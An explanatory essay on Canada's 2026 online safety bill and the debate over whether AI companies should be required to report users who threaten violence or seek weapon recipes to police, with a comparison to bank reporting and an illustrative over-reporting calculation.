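The Canadian government introduced an online safety bill in June 2026. In the version in House of Commons of Canada's *Bill C-34* (2026), a chatbot must end a conversation immediately if a user expresses an intention to kill or seriously injure someone, and direct the user to a crisis service where a human is available. The chatbot sections do not require the company to tell the police.

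They do require each company to give a new Digital Safety Commission a plan that sets out its criteria, "if any", for notifying the police when there are reasonable grounds to suspect a risk of death or serious injury. The plan must also state how many notifications the company made, to which forces and in what circumstances. The wording is close to the banking test, but a company could apparently comply by stating that it has no criteria. The public could read most of the plan, but not the circumstances of the notifications or any other details about them that might harm an investigation.

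A reporting duty could still come later. The bill lets the government add measures by regulation for users who express an intention to kill, and the Commission could issue guidance on when to contact the police, as GALA, a network of advertising lawyers, points out. Law professor Geist's *Has the Government Read Its Own Bill?* (2026) criticises the government for leaving dozens of important issues to future regulations. MediaPolicy.ca's *The Safe Social Media Act is primed for amendments* (2026) reports that the bill was still in committee on 5 December and that members will turn to amendments in the new year.

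The bill covers chatbots that are open to the public and can imitate a lasting human relationship. A specialist cybersecurity model that only approved organisations can use would probably fall outside it.

Other politicians want to go further. British Columbia's attorney general has asked for changes to the Criminal Code to make AI companies easier to hold accountable. Ujjal Dosanjh, a former attorney general of the province, wants it to make reporting such threats to the police mandatory, according to kylaleelawyer, a newsletter by a lawyer there.

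### Should AI companies have to report?

Child safety reports are one category that already works like bank reporting. OpenAI sends reports of child sexual abuse material and child endangerment to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children, an American non-profit organisation. OpenAI says the centre reviews them and passes them on to law enforcement. A financial intelligence unit does much the same with banks' reports. OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* page lists 126,597 of these child safety reports for the first half of 2026.

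Reports about violence are far rarer. Inshorts' *OpenAI staff flagged violent users, it failed to report them*, summarising the Wall Street Journal, says OpenAI makes 15 to 30 police referrals in a typical year. Some employees wanted more referrals, while the company's lawyers argued for users' privacy.

The main argument for a duty to report is that companies have little incentive to do so voluntarily. A ban is quick and private, while a report may bring bad publicity and questions about what the model told the user. Tim Marple, a former member of OpenAI's investigations team, says in NPR's *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety* (2026) that Tumbler Ridge shows the risks of letting AI companies regulate themselves instead of requiring them to report violent threats. A law could also protect staff who report in good faith, as Recommendation 21 does for bank employees.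 Without that protection, a company may worry more about being sued by an innocent user it reported than by a victim who has not yet been identified.

Reporting AI users, however, intrudes more on privacy than reporting bank customers. A bank's report describes payments, whereas an AI company's report might contain what someone wrote about an illness, a violent fantasy or the plot of a novel. People who expect the police to read their conversations, including some who would have accepted help, may stop mentioning violent thoughts.

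Over-reporting is also likely. The Epoch Times article *Bill C-34's AI provisions put privacy and access to information at risk*, which a Canadian civil-liberties group republished, argues that unclear duties and large fines will push AI companies to do more than the law requires. Invented figures illustrate the possible scale. Suppose a chatbot has 500 million users, 500 of whom are planning serious violence, and its software flags 450 of them along with 1 in 10,000 of the other users, or about 50,000 people. Staff then decide which cases to report.

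| How staff decide | Planners reported | Other people reported | Share of reports that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| They report only strong cases, and drop 20% of the planners and 98% of the others | 360 | 1,000 | 26% |
| They fear a fine for any miss, and drop 5% of the planners and 80% of the others | 428 | 10,000 | 4% |

Fear of a fine leads to 68 more planners being reported to the police, along with 9,000 more innocent people. Some would defend this because one planner can kill many people. But the police would also have nearly eight times as many reports to read, and could miss an urgent one.

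A narrow reporting duty is therefore easier to defend than a copy of the banking rule. It could apply when trained reviewers have reasonable grounds to suspect that a user intends to kill or seriously injure someone, or is trying to make a weapon that could. The law should protect reports made in good faith and punish companies that have no working process, but not those that misjudge one case. In April, American regulators proposed treating banks' programmes in a similar way. A central body would also need to sort the reports, as happens with child-safety reports. A duty to report any "suspicious use" would be much harder to justify, because nobody has defined ordinary use of a chatbot.

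The duty to report should cover weapons as well as threats, as cases involving biology show. The Decoder's *Hundreds asked ChatGPT for poison and bioweapon recipes*, citing the Wall Street Journal, reports that OpenAI suspended the accounts of users who had asked for such recipes, but that it did not tell the authorities and was not legally required to. OpenAI's stated policy is that it "may notify" the police in egregious cases of biological misuse.

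A report about a customer in a trusted access programme would be most useful, because the company would know the customer's verified name and approved purpose, and could show the police how the requests departed from that purpose. For an ordinary account, the company might have only an email address and a payment card.
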